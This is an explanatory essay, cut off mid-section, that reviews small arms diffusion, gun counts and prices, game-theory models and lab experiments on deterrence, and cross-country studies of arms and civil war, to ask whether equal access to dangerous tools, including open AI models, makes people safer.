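# What small arms research says about giving everyone access to dangerous tools, and what it implies for open AI

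## What small arms are and what equal access means

People have long asked whether they are safer when attackers and defenders can all get the same guns. They now ask the same about artificial intelligence, where one argument for openly available models is that they let defenders keep pace with attackers. Guns have the longer record, since farmers, gangs, rebels and police forces have carried much the same rifles for decades, in places with strong governments and in places with almost none.

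### The weapons and why they spread

The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005) defines small arms and light weapons together as lethal weapons that a person can carry and that use an explosive to fire a projectile. Small arms are for one user and include pistols, rifles, sub-machine guns, assault rifles and light machine guns. Light weapons are mostly for a crew of two or three and include heavy machine guns, grenade launchers, portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, and mortars under 100 millimetres. According to EUNPDC, a European research consortium on disarmament, no definition is universally accepted. Boutwell and Klare's *Light Weapons and Civil Violence* also includes hand grenades, which do not fire a projectile. Most statistics cover only firearms, so they leave out much of the heavier equipment.

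Boutwell and Klare, looking back on the civil wars of the 1990s, traced the spread of these weapons largely to the weapons' own properties. Making a rifle takes little advanced technology. They counted more than three hundred manufacturers of light weapons, ammunition and related equipment in fifty countries, while only a dozen or so countries could build modern tanks, planes and warships. A child can use an assault rifle with little training. Because the rifle has few moving parts, one made twenty years ago often works as well as a new one. Smugglers can also hide it in ordinary cargo. Boutwell and Klare reserved the word "proliferation" for major weapons passing from a few producing states to other states, and called the spread of small arms "diffusion" because these weapons spread beyond governments to militias, insurgents and criminals.

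Durable weapons also get resold. When rich armies re-equip, their old weapons go to poorer armies. The Small Arms Survey (2006), a research centre in Geneva, estimated that up to 14 million weapons moved this way over 50 years. Other guns leave state arsenals through corruption, looting or covert supply. Boutwell and Klare report that the US Central Intelligence Agency helped supply about three million Kalashnikov-type rifles to Afghan rebels during the Soviet occupation, and that thousands of them later turned up in Kashmir and elsewhere. Weapons from Libya's 2011 war turned up in Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, according to UN News' *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns* (2026).

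Once a government lets guns out, it mostly cannot get them back. The Small Arms Survey (2007) reported that at least 8.5 million small arms had been destroyed in an organised way since 1991, about one per cent of the world total it estimated at the time.

### How many guns there are

The Small Arms Survey estimates that the world had about one billion firearms at the end of 2017. Civilians held 857 million of them (85 per cent), armies 133 million and police forces 23 million. Americans owned 393 million, or about 121 for every 100 residents, compared with 53 in Yemen and less than one in Japan and Indonesia. There is no newer global count, and the Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* database still gives the 2017 figures. The number is probably higher now. Reported exports of small arms grew much faster than inflation, from 5 billion dollars in 2019 to 9.2 billion in 2024, according to the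 Survey's *Global update*.

These totals are estimates based on data of uneven quality. The Small Arms Survey's *Estimating Civilian Owned Firearms* (2011) describes five ways to estimate a national total: registration records, expert opinion, household surveys, proxies such as national income or the share of suicides by gun, and comparison with a similar country that has better data. Each has problems. Only 12 per cent of the world's civilian guns are registered, according to GI-TOC's *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2024), and expert estimates for both Switzerland and Yemen have differed by a factor of ten. One county in northern Kenya applies a ten per cent ratio to its household census. *Monitoring Civilian Firearms in Borderlands* (Carlson and Wairagu, 2026) criticises this method because the estimate changes only when the census does.

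The country table in the Small Arms Survey's *Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017* shows how rough the estimates are. Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar and Kuwait all have exactly 16.7 guns per 100 people, because the Survey estimated all four by analogy. China has an estimated 49.7 million civilian guns, of which 680,000 are registered. Between the 2007 and 2018 publications, Pakistan's estimate rose from 18 million to 43.9 million and Germany's fell from 25 million to 15.8 million, though the actual number of guns is unlikely to have changed that much. Karp (2018), in *Global Breakdown of Firearms Numbers*, attributes some of the changes across countries to better reporting or more complete estimates, which is a reason to be cautious about trends. Swissinfo's *Global firearm count surpasses one billion* reports that the stock doubled in 20 years, but the Survey's own totals rose by 16 per cent in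 eleven years, from 875 million in 2006 to 1,013 million in 2017.

Even less is known about state holdings. Karp (2018) reports in *Military Firearms Holdings, 2017* that the Survey asked more than 100 governments about their armies' guns and only eight gave a total.

The larger problem with using the count to judge who can attack whom is that it treats every gun alike, so a farmer's old shotgun adds as much as a machine gun. It also classes the guns of gangs and rebel groups as "civilian". In the Survey's 2011 breakdown, these groups, which do much of the organised killing, held between 3 and 12 million of the 650 million civilian guns, or less than two per cent. If a national total doubled, nobody could tell from that alone whether these groups had become stronger or weaker relative to their victims.

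### What a rifle costs

Prices measure access better than counts do, since they show what a buyer without government backing has to pay. In *Weaponomics*, the economist Phillip Killicoat built the first cross-country index of these prices from field reports and journalists' accounts of what non-government buyers paid for Kalashnikov assault rifles. The Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007) reports that his data consisted of 326 observations from 115 countries between 1986 and 2005, with an average price of 471 dollars.

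| Region | Average price (USD) | Lowest | Highest | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 156 | 12 | 500 | 80 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 303 | 50 | 1,200 | 55 |
| Americas | 520 | 25 | 2,400 | 47 |
| Asia | 631 | 40 | 6,000 | 81 |
| Middle East | 869 | 150 | 3,000 | 29 |
| Western Europe | 927 | 225 | 1,500 | 34 |

Rifles cost more where governments were more effective. They cost less in countries with a legacy of civil war and where neighbouring states spent heavily on their armies, the latter of which fits the idea that weapons leak across borders. Rifles were about 200 dollars cheaper in Africa, even after Killicoat allowed for income, regulation and past wars. He attributed this to porous borders, but his explanation is a guess because he had no direct measure of porousness and used location in Africa as a stand-in. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which many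 people blame for making rifles cheap and plentiful, made no significant difference to prices, though he had only 45 observations from before it.

Killicoat's price data are rough. Reporters may pick out extreme prices, and countries with wars nearby are over-represented. In the only 22 cases with several reports for the same country and period, the prices differed by less than 30 per cent on average, which is good enough to tell 150 dollars from 900. Better price series now exist. The Small Arms Survey (2013) had informants collect monthly prices from illicit markets in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, and *Illicit Small Arms Prices* (Marsh and McDougal, 2021) introduced two larger datasets.

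### What "symmetric" leaves open

Symmetric access means that markets and laws let attackers and defenders obtain the same tool on similar terms. It does not imply that both sides hold the same amount, that they can use it equally well, or that the tool helps defence as much as attack, though people tend to read these claims into the word "symmetric" when they argue about access.

Two villages near the same arms market may hold different numbers of guns. Both may face the same price, but one may sell its cattle for rifles while the other keeps its cattle. Or one may get its guns for free, because governments often give them to the militias they favour.

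Equal access to guns does not give people equal skill or organisation. An assault rifle narrows the gap in skill between a soldier and an amateur, which is a large part of its appeal to irregular forces, but it does much less to narrow the gap between an organised group and separate individuals. If thirty men with a rifle each train together and raid thirty households that also have one rifle each, the two sides have the same number of guns, but the raiders choose the night and face one household at a time.

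The effect of equal access also depends on the tool. A rifle protects its owner only if he can threaten or shoot the attacker, and a victim taken by surprise may do neither. A rifle can also be used to raid the neighbours, while a wall is of little use for that. Putting a rifle in every house therefore doesn't determine whether raiders or households have the advantage, which depends on things like warning time and terrain.

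Whether equal access helps defenders also depends on which defenders are meant. Boutwell and Klare observed that rapid-fire weapons gave non-state groups firepower that often matched or exceeded that of the national police. This made the distribution of force more equal, but it left families who relied on the police less protected.

### Deterrence, the offence-defence balance and the state

The hopeful case for equal access relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than he gains. A robber risks more if his victim has a gun at home, but he is also more likely to succeed if he has one himself. Arming both deters the robbery only if the first effect outweighs the second, so the argument needs evidence about their relative size.

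The offence-defence balance describes how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for armies as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender's army cost 100 million dollars and an attacker needs a 300 million dollar army to take its ground, the ratio is three and defence has the advantage. If the attacker needs only 50 million, the ratio is one half and attack has the advantage. The idea also applies to raids, robberies and massacres, but the definition then needs a goal other than taking territory, and the costs are much harder to observe.

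State fragility is a government's inability to enforce law, collect taxes and control organised violence on its territory. A working state is the main alternative to protecting oneself, and guns can weaken it. In Haiti, criminal groups used trafficked weapons to expand their territory and challenge the state's authority, as the UN disarmament official Adedeji Ebo told the Security Council (Ebo (2025), in *Remarks for the Open Debate of the United Nations Security Council*).

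Whether equal access made people safer therefore depends on four outcomes: how often attacks happen, how many people die in each one, who dies, and what happens to the state. One can improve while another gets worse. If a district goes from ten raids a year with one death each to four raids with five deaths each, deterrence has reduced the number of raids, but the death toll has doubled. The toll can also stay the same while more of the dead are bystanders and fewer are fighters. Ebo cited at least 48,000 conflict-related civilian deaths in 2024, with small arms responsible for up to 30 per cent of civilian deaths in certain conflict areas, so most civilian deaths even in those areas had other causes.

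Worldwide totals are of little help in judging how access to guns affects deaths. GI-TOC reports that the rate of firearm deaths fell from 3.9 to 2.7 per 100,000 people between 2016 and 2020, while the number of guns almost certainly grew. That could mean that guns deter violence, or that a few wars had wound down.

### Guns follow fear

The main difficulty of the field is that danger makes people buy guns. Carlson and Wairagu describe how herders in northern Kenya keep firearms to protect livestock and to secure pasture and water, in places where the state provides little security. Swissinfo reports that citizens in Mexico are arming themselves in response to criminal violence. When a researcher finds many guns and many killings in the same place, the guns may have caused the killings, the killings may have led people to buy guns, or the absence of police may have caused both. Ebo called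 the proliferation of firearms "both a symptom and a driver" of crises, which is probably right but does not establish how large each effect is.

Prices can help show whether guns make war more likely or fear of war leads people to buy guns. Fear should raise prices by increasing demand, while a flood of supply lowers them. In Iraq, Kalashnikovs sold for 80 to 150 dollars before the 2003 invasion and for 50 to 80 after looters emptied the army's stockpiles, then rose to 400 to 800 by 2006 as Iraqis armed themselves for a long conflict. Killicoat found that cheaper rifles went with a higher risk of civil war, and that a 10 per cent rise in the world price went with a fall in risk of about 0.5 per cent. If fear alone explained why guns and war go together, war should instead tend to break out where guns are expensive. His result held up when he used statistical methods meant to separate cause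 from consequence.

The effect is modest, and it doesn't settle whether cheap rifles cause war. Killicoat's results show that ineffective government makes rifles cheap, and it also makes rebellion easier. Past wars leave behind both cheap rifles and grudges. He controlled for other known causes of war, but measures of things like bureaucratic competence are crude, and the effects they miss can be wrongly attributed to gun prices.

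Fear-driven buying makes guns look more harmful than they are, and it could hide a real protective effect, because the most heavily armed villages would be in the most dangerous places. Random mistakes in gun counts instead make a real relationship look weaker than it is. More data of the same kind will not fix either problem. Researchers need to study a change in the gun supply that local fear did not cause.

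## Game theory and laboratory games: when arming both sides deters attack

Arming both sides makes it more dangerous to attack, but it can also make it more dangerous to wait for the other side to attack. Economists have built models to work out when the deterrent effect is stronger, and experimenters have tested similar ideas on students who play for money. This work identifies what someone would need to know about a weapon and the people holding it to predict whether equal access keeps the peace, but it doesn't measure what guns do in a real village.

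### Two armed neighbours

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model two groups that live next to each other indefinitely. In each period, both groups decide at the same moment whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, each receives π, the benefit of one period of peace (a year's harvest, say), and they face the same choice again in the next period. If either attacks, war begins, and each group receives one of three payoffs that sum up everything it can expect from then on:

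- F goes to a group that strikes first against a peaceful neighbour.
- W goes to each group if both attack at once.
- S goes to a group that stays peaceful while its neighbour attacks.

They assume that F is larger than W and W is larger than S, so in a war the side that attacks by surprise does best and the side that is surprised does worst. A group's war payoffs rise with its own weapons and fall with its neighbour's. If both add the same amount, all three payoffs fall, because war does more damage.

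The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a group puts on the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a harvest next year counts for 90 per cent of the same harvest now. Permanent peace is worth π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1−δ), which is 100 when a harvest is worth 10 and δ is 0.9.

Suppose first that both groups know exactly what peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows. A group that expects its neighbour to stay peaceful only compares the value of lasting peace, π/(1−δ), with the payoff from a surprise attack, F. Peace is therefore possible if F is at most π/(1−δ). The difference F − π/(1−δ) is the predatory incentive, meaning what a group gains by attacking a neighbour who would have stayed peaceful. W and S don't matter here, because a group that is certain of peace doesn't fear a surprise attack.

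In this version of the model, more weapons on both sides always help, because they lower F and leave the value of peace unchanged. This is the simplest hopeful case for equal access. Even here, peace is possible but not guaranteed. If each group is sure the other will attack, both do best to attack, because W is larger than S.

### What fear adds

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, quote an example that the economist Thomas Schelling gave in 1960. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, so neither has a predatory incentive to shoot. Each may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is about to.

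Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this fear by letting the value of peace vary a little from period to period and giving each group its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. Each group attacks if its estimate falls below some cut-off. A group whose estimate is just above the cut-off knows that its neighbour's may be just below. Strategic risk is this uncertainty about whether the other side will attack, which arises because the groups see the situation slightly differently. It makes the decision to attack depend also on the pre-emptive incentive, W − S, which is the gain from attacking rather than waiting when the neighbour is about to attack.

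The condition for peace between equally armed groups comes from looking at a group whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. Its neighbour's estimate is about as likely to be above the cut-off as below it, so the group puts the chance of an attack at one half. If it stays peaceful, it can expect half of π/(1−δ) plus half of S. If it attacks, it can expect half of F plus half of W. Staying peaceful is better only if

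F − π/(1−δ) + W − S < 0.

So peace requires the predatory and pre-emptive incentives to add up to less than zero. Because W − S is always positive, this condition is harder to meet than the one under full information. It applies even when estimates of the harvest are almost perfectly accurate, because a group near the cut-off is still unsure which side of it the neighbour is on.

The uncertainty can have several sources. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes doubt about a rival's aims or strength, misperception (imperfect observation of what the rival did), and misunderstanding (uncertainty about what the rival saw or how much it trusts you). In its example from ancient Greece, Athens might build ships only to preserve the status quo and believe that Sparta understands this, while Sparta sees the ships as a threat. Similarly, a village that buys rifles to guard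 its cattle can wrongly assume that its neighbours know why it bought them.

### Why rifles could be worse than clubs or bombs

Arming both sides lowers F, which helps peace. It also lowers W and S, and if S falls much faster than W, the pre-emptive incentive grows and can outweigh the gain from a lower F. The invented numbers below show how this can happen, with lasting peace worth 100 in every row.

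| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Predatory incentive (F − 100) | Pre-emptive incentive (W − S) | Sum | Peace under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 95 | 93 | 91 | −5 | 2 | −3 | Holds |
| Rifles | 90 | 75 | 55 | −10 | 20 | +10 | Fails |
| Extreme weapons | −100 | −104 | −107 | −200 | 3 | −197 | Holds |

With full information, peace would be possible in all three cases, because F is always below 100, and it would be safer with rifles than with clubs. But when each group fears that the other may attack, peace is less safe with rifles than with clubs. A group with almost no weapons should attack only if it thinks the chance of an attack by its neighbour is above 71 per cent. With rifles on both sides, that threshold falls to 33 per cent, and with extreme weapons it is over 98 per cent.

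The reason is that the advantage of surprise depends on the weapons. A village surprised by men with clubs can still fight back, so it loses little by having waited. Riflemen who arrive at dawn can kill most of the defenders before anyone reaches for a gun, so the village would have lost far less if it had been ready or had attacked. With extreme weapons, both sides lose nearly everything no matter who starts, so neither gains by going first.

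Chassang and Padró i Miquel derive this pattern from an S-shaped curve, in which damage rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as arsenals grow. They treat surprise as a multiplier that raises the effective size of the attacker's arsenal and lowers the victim's. At some intermediate arsenal size, only the surprised victim's damage is on the steep part of the curve, so a few more weapons on each side hurt victims much more than attackers. Once arsenals are so large that damage has levelled off for everyone, the order of attack hardly matters. In a scaling model by the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, extra investment by both sides similarly favours attack at first and defence later.

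They offered this as a possible answer to the puzzle that many people credit nuclear weapons with keeping the Cold War from becoming a shooting war, but blame semi-automatic rifles for prolonging Africa's civil wars. It isn't evidence about rifles, because they didn't measure F, W or S for any weapon, and the mathematics doesn't show that rifles are on the steep part of the curve. A critic who thinks an armed household can usually shoot back in time should put S close to W, and the model would then imply that guns deter attack. The disagreement is therefore about how well a surprised defender does. Things that raise S without raising F, such as walls, lookouts and dogs, help peace whichever side is right.

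Baliga and Sjöström find a similar hump in a different model, in which two players share a disputed territory and each may demand more of it. If only one makes a demand, the other can give way or fight. When the cost of fighting is low, raising it somewhat leads to more conflict, because each player expects the other to give up more land to avoid a fight and so is more tempted to make a demand. Once the cost is so high that the other side would give up everything, raising it further only makes players more cautious. With two equal players, the turning point comes where the cost of conflict plus the first mover's advantage equals one half. The cost is a share of the whole territory's value, and the advantage is an increase in the chance of winning. If the advantage is 0.1, raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 makes conflict more likely, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 makes it less likely. Surprise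 attacks play no part in this model, so the finding that moderately destructive weapons can be the worst does not depend only on the S-shaped curve.

### What people have to lose

The same weapons can be safe in one place and dangerous in another, because peace is worth more in some places. In the invented example, peace between groups with rifles fails when it is worth 100 but would hold if it were worth more than 110. So peace might hold in a rich valley but not in a poor one next to it.

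Chassang and Padró i Miquel treat the value of peace as fixed and say that linking it to investment and future conflict is an obvious next step. Samuel Lee, Ilari Passivirta and Alexander Zentefis have since done so in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026). In their theory, deadlier weapons deter some fights but make the remaining ones deadlier, and people who may die young have less reason to invest in a farm or a trade. When returns on investment are high, deterrence outweighs this effect, people build things worth protecting, and peace strengthens. But people stop investing when returns are low, which leaves them with less to lose and more willing to fight, and deadlier weapons make this worse.

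*When Do Weapons Make Things Worse?* (City Journal, 2026) explains that the theory also separates a weapon's lethality, which deters attack, from its "offensive advantage", the ability to finish a fight before the other side can respond, which undoes deterrence. This is close to the gap between W and S. The article says the theory's support consists of four historical episodes that historians can argue about, and calls the theory a framework rather than hard proof, which seems fair. If the theory is right, though, a study that averages the effect of guns over rich and poor places could find almost no effect even if guns help in some of them and do great harm in others.

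Arms also cost money even if nobody uses them, and counting wars alone would miss that expense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter them. As attack gets easier, the states' welfare falls at first and then partly recovers.

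### Unequal arms and outside help

Under full information, inequality between the two groups can only hurt peace, because the stronger group has more to gain from attacking. Under strategic risk, inequality can help preserve peace, because it can leave both groups with little reason to strike first. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker group loses badly whoever starts the war.

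For unequal groups, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition compares two products. Peace holds if each group would lose by attacking a peaceful neighbour and the product of these losses, each equal to π/(1−δ) − F, is larger than the product of the two pre-emptive incentives. In the rifle example, each group would lose 10 by attacking and has a pre-emptive incentive of 20, so the products are 100 and 400 and peace fails. If one group got many more rifles, its payoffs might become F = 95, W = 90 and S = 86, while its neighbour's might fall to 40, 30 and 25. The losses from attacking would then be 5 and 60, with a product of 300, and the pre-emptive incentives would be 4 and 5, with a product of 20. Peace would therefore hold, although it failed when the groups were equal.

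The weaker group still needs some weapons to deter an attack. If it gave up its remaining rifles and the stronger group's F rose to 105, the stronger group would gain more from attacking than from lasting peace. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that "restrained superiority" may be the most peaceful arrangement and that outsiders who try to even up the two sides may do harm. The model counts only attacks, so a dominant group that takes a share of its neighbour's cattle each year by threat alone would count as being at peace.

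Fear also changes how outside help works. With full information, peacekeepers who arrive late make war more likely, because they cut short the long war that would have punished the attacker. Under strategic risk, they also limit what a surprised group can lose, which gives everyone less reason to strike early. The promise of even late help makes peace easier to keep if victims of surprise fall further behind as a war goes on, but if they can recover and retaliate, only the promise of early help does.

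Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume, however, that peacekeepers impose a settlement in which both groups do equally well. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993), the political scientist Barry Posen observed that the United Nations usually negotiates a ceasefire after one side has won ground, and so protects that side's gains. A group that expects this has more reason to attack quickly. Whether a protector calms fear therefore depends on whether it reverses the gains from a surprise attack or preserves them.

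### The security dilemma between ethnic groups

Posen mainly examined what happens when a common government collapses and neighbouring ethnic groups must suddenly protect themselves. He applied the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. In this dilemma, a group takes steps to make itself safer, its neighbours feel threatened and respond, and everyone may end up less safe even though nobody wanted to expand.

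He argued that the dilemma is worst under two conditions, both common when empires break up. One is that people cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones. New groups mostly have infantry with light weapons, and how dangerous infantry is depends largely on how united and committed the soldiers are. A group that builds up its unity for defence therefore looks more capable of attack. Its neighbours judge its intentions from history, which they often know from family stories and politicians' speeches, and they tend to assume the worst.

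The other condition is that attacking works better than defending. Members of one group often live in pockets surrounded by another, and their relatives may believe that only a fast offensive can save them. Small armed bands can also empty a town by terrorising its people, and simple modern weapons such as machine guns and mortars let them do more damage. Posen had in mind victims with few weapons or none, which a supporter of equal access could take as a reason to arm the town. But arming it would recreate the dilemma, because its rifles would look offensive to the people in the next town.

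Yugoslavia is hard to reconcile with the view that widespread arms and training are enough to deter attack. Its military system had trained most men for war and spread infantry weapons across the country. Serbs and Croats also remembered the Second World War, in which about a million Yugoslavs died, many of them civilians murdered in raids. In October 1990 the Yugoslav army began to impound heavy weapons stored in Croatia for the republic's territorial defence forces, and the Croats sped up their preparations. Serbia had a large military advantage but expected it to shrink as Croatia won recognition and allies.

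A group with that last motive attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, which makes the war preventive rather than pre-emptive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model keeps weapons fixed, so it cannot produce a preventive war. In the bargaining experiment in *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that players fought fewer such wars when the coming shift in power was smaller, when they could communicate, and when they dealt with each other repeatedly. Groups in Yugoslavia had several motives for war at once, so the case cannot show how much of the violence came from fear of an imminent attack.

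Posen thought in 1993 that Russia and Ukraine were in less danger, partly because both had former Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. He warned that the balance could become dangerous if Ukraine gave up its weapons. Ukraine did so during the 1990s, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. This fits his warning, though Russia attacked a weaker neighbour that was not about to attack it, which looks more like predation than fear.

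Scholars still disagree about how much the type of weapon matters. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in the security dilemma, so they almost always compete for security, and that theories based on the offence-defence balance explain this competition less well. Unlike great powers, villages and street gangs usually have at least a weak government above them, so the strength of their fear can vary much more.

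### Guns and the predictability of fights

Guns can cause more fights even if nobody attacks by surprise. Donohue and Levitt (1998), in *Guns, Violence, and the Efficiency of Illegal Markets*, argued that guns make the outcome of a fight harder to predict, and so make fights more frequent. People in illegal trades cannot take a dispute to court, but if everyone knows who would win a fight, the weaker person gives way without one. A gun makes a small man as dangerous as a large one, so both may think they have a good chance of winning.

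Suppose two drug dealers want a street corner worth 100, and each would lose 30 on average in injuries and lost business if they fought. Without guns, the larger dealer wins nine times out of ten. The smaller one can expect to gain 10 from the corner and lose 30 in the fight, a net loss of 20, so he leaves. If guns make the odds even, each can expect 50 minus 30, a net gain of 20, and neither has a reason to leave. But guns also make fights more harmful. If the average loss from a fight rises above 50, both dealers can expect to end up worse off by fighting, and deterrence returns. So arming both sides leads to more fighting only if guns even out the odds faster than they raise the losses from a fight.

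The small dealer is better off armed because he no longer has to hand over the corner without a fight. But giving him a chance of winning also leads to more fights, and bystanders get shot in them. This is awkward for people who praise the gun as an equaliser. A person can reasonably think the change is worth it for potential victims of extortion and still accept that it leads to more shootings.

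*Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones* (O'Flaherty and Sethi, 2010), a study of murder in Newark, New Jersey, gives some evidence that fear matters with real guns. It reports that Newark had 105 murders in 2006, almost twice as many as in 2000. At the national murder rate, it would have had sixteen. Gun killings account for the increase, but the number of shootings hardly changed. Shootings became deadlier because more of them involved several shots, the weapons were of higher calibre, and the shooters hit their targets more often.

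O'Flaherty and Sethi explain this with a model in which people kill to avoid being killed. If a man in a dispute thinks his rival is more likely to kill him, he has more reason to kill first and to make sure he succeeds. His rival reasons the same way. A small change in outside conditions can then push a city's murder rate much higher, and restoring the old conditions may not bring it back down. The changes they point to are a prosecutor's office in disarray, a weakened police department, fewer people in prison and a prison reorganisation that helped gang members build networks.

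Police records fit the story loosely. Murders that police attributed to disputes rose from 3 in 2000 to 36 in 2006. Murders with unknown motives fell from 27 to 11 over the same years, so some of the rise may come from better recording. O'Flaherty and Sethi do not think a spread of guns was an important cause. If they are right, murders in Newark nearly doubled while access to guns stayed much the same, because the courts and police that had kept people from fearing each other had weakened.

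### Buying rockets in the laboratory

Experiments can hold constant factors that vary together in places like Newark. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) anonymously paired 228 students at Monash University for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player chose between two lotteries and earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars. The player could also spend one dollar on a "rocket" and 1.50 dollars on a strike against the other player. The final round allowed only strikes. The instructions used neutral terms, with "tokens" for rockets and "deactivate" for strike.

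A strike ruined the player with fewer rockets, whoever launched it, or both players if they had the same number. A ruined player lost all earnings so far, received only 10 per cent of later lottery winnings and could no longer strike. Neither rockets nor strikes earned money, so two players who care only about money, and know this about each other, should never buy a rocket or strike.

Many did both. Abbink and colleagues ran four versions of the game:

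| Version | What the players faced | Pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Both start with no rockets and see each other's stock | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Hidden | Both start with no rockets and cannot see the other's stock | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| Asymmetry | One starts half a rocket ahead; both see the stocks | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Trade | As in Asymmetry, but the pair can also share 7 dollars each round if they agree on a split | 26 | 7 (27%) |

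A balance of power kept the peace in the base version. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, so neither ever got ahead, and none of these pairs fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap opened. When the experimenters made balance impossible by giving one player half a rocket, the share of pairs with a strike rose from 45 to 70 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty, so this comparison is only moderately strong evidence.

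Equal access did not guarantee that balance. Both players started with the same money and could buy rockets at the same price, yet more than half of the pairs became unequal because one player chose not to buy in some round, perhaps out of trust or thrift. The period when only one side is armed can be especially dangerous, as it was in New Zealand's Musket Wars, when Māori tribes with muskets raided tribes without them. Peace through balance was also expensive, since each player in base pairs that never fought spent about 10.40 dollars on rockets out of a possible 12.

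Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theoretical result that inequality can help peace fits the asymmetry version better than it first seems to. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart, so that one more purchase could have reversed the lead. Of the nine pairs that stayed peaceful, seven had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player with a small, unstable lead has a reason to strike before losing it, while a player with a large lead has time to respond. But nine pairs is a very small sample, and players who were peaceful anyway may have let the gap grow.

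Hiding the rockets cut the share of pairs with a strike to 10 per cent. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point, but none of these pairs fought, because the stronger player could not know that a strike was safe. All three strikes were between equally armed players and ruined both, and one of those players said the strike was a mistake. Players still spent about 7.60 dollars each on rockets, compared with 7.20 in the base version. Afterwards, 82 per cent of those who bought rockets in these two versions said they did so for security, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike.

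Trade reduced strikes even though one player always started ahead. Most pairs quickly settled on an equal split of the 7 dollars, and a strike would have ended these payments for both players. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's terms, trade raised the value of peace without changing the weapons.

### Why the rockets resemble nuclear weapons

Rockets kept the peace between equals in this game because the rules made a strike against an equal ruin both players. Abbink and colleagues designed this rule to match mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. F, W and S are therefore nearly the same for equals. The predatory incentive is strongly negative and the pre-emptive incentive is about zero, as in the "extreme weapons" row of the invented example, where both theories of peace, with and without fear,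 predict that deterrence works.

No such rule applies to rifles, since a man who ambushes an equally armed neighbour usually survives. Hidden rifles would also deter attacks less than hidden rockets do in the game. A player who attacks an opponent who is secretly just as well armed is certain to be ruined, while a raider who surprises a household with a hidden rifle runs only some risk that somebody will reach the rifle in time.

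An earlier experiment, Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), is closer to an ambush. Two players accumulated earnings over many rounds, and either could deactivate the other at any time without buying weapons first. The victim lost all earnings, faced much lower payoffs afterwards and could no longer strike. Both players were equally able to attack, but only striking first guaranteed safety. The attacker gained no money, yet Abbink and colleagues report that fear led up to 80 per cent of subjects to strike.

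Abbink and de Haan ran four treatments to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found that no players attacked purely out of spite, but that players strongly feared the other would. Mutual trust could reduce the hostility considerably. The players were therefore more like Schelling's householder and burglar, who each fear the other will shoot first, than like raiders.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for the gap between 45 and 80 per cent to measure the effect of retaliation alone. A third experiment, *The Costs of Conflict*, varied the damage from fighting more directly. Over repeated rounds, subjects chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when the damage grew with the amount of arms than when it did not. This supports the claim that destructive weapons can deter.

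Laboratory games could mislead in either direction when applied to guns. They may make people look too fearful, because anonymous students cannot talk to each other, build a reputation or call the police. They may also make conflict look too rare, because players never profit from striking, while a real raider can steal a herd of cattle. The stakes in the games are also tiny compared with a life.

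Some armed communities have something like the rule in the rocket game. If a man's brothers will hunt down whoever kills him, a successful ambush does not make the attacker safe. According to City Journal, blood feuds play this role in medieval Iceland in the theory of Lee, Passivirta and Zentefis. Attackers there are deterred by the family's ability to find the killer and hit back, which a rifle in the victim's own house does not provide. A rifle in every house could therefore deter attacks where families or neighbours reliably retaliate, and encourage them where a surprise attack leaves nobody able or willing to respond.

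## Cross-country statistics on arms imports, civil war and deaths

Political scientists have tested whether arms start civil wars or make them deadlier by comparing many countries over many years. Most of this research measures government imports, because governments report much of their trade and rebels report none. It therefore mostly tests what happens when one side gets more weapons, rather than when both sides have equal access. The type of weapon a study counts also matters, because both sides use small arms, but major weapons, such as tanks, artillery, aircraft and missiles, rarely reach rebels before a war begins.

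### Whether arms imports start wars

*The build-up of coercive capacities* (Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, 2018) studied major weapons and left out small arms. It compared 137 countries from 1949 to 2013, using arms delivery figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which are based on what the weapons cost to produce. It counted a civil war as starting in a year when it killed at least 25 people, unless the same conflict had broken out in the previous two years.

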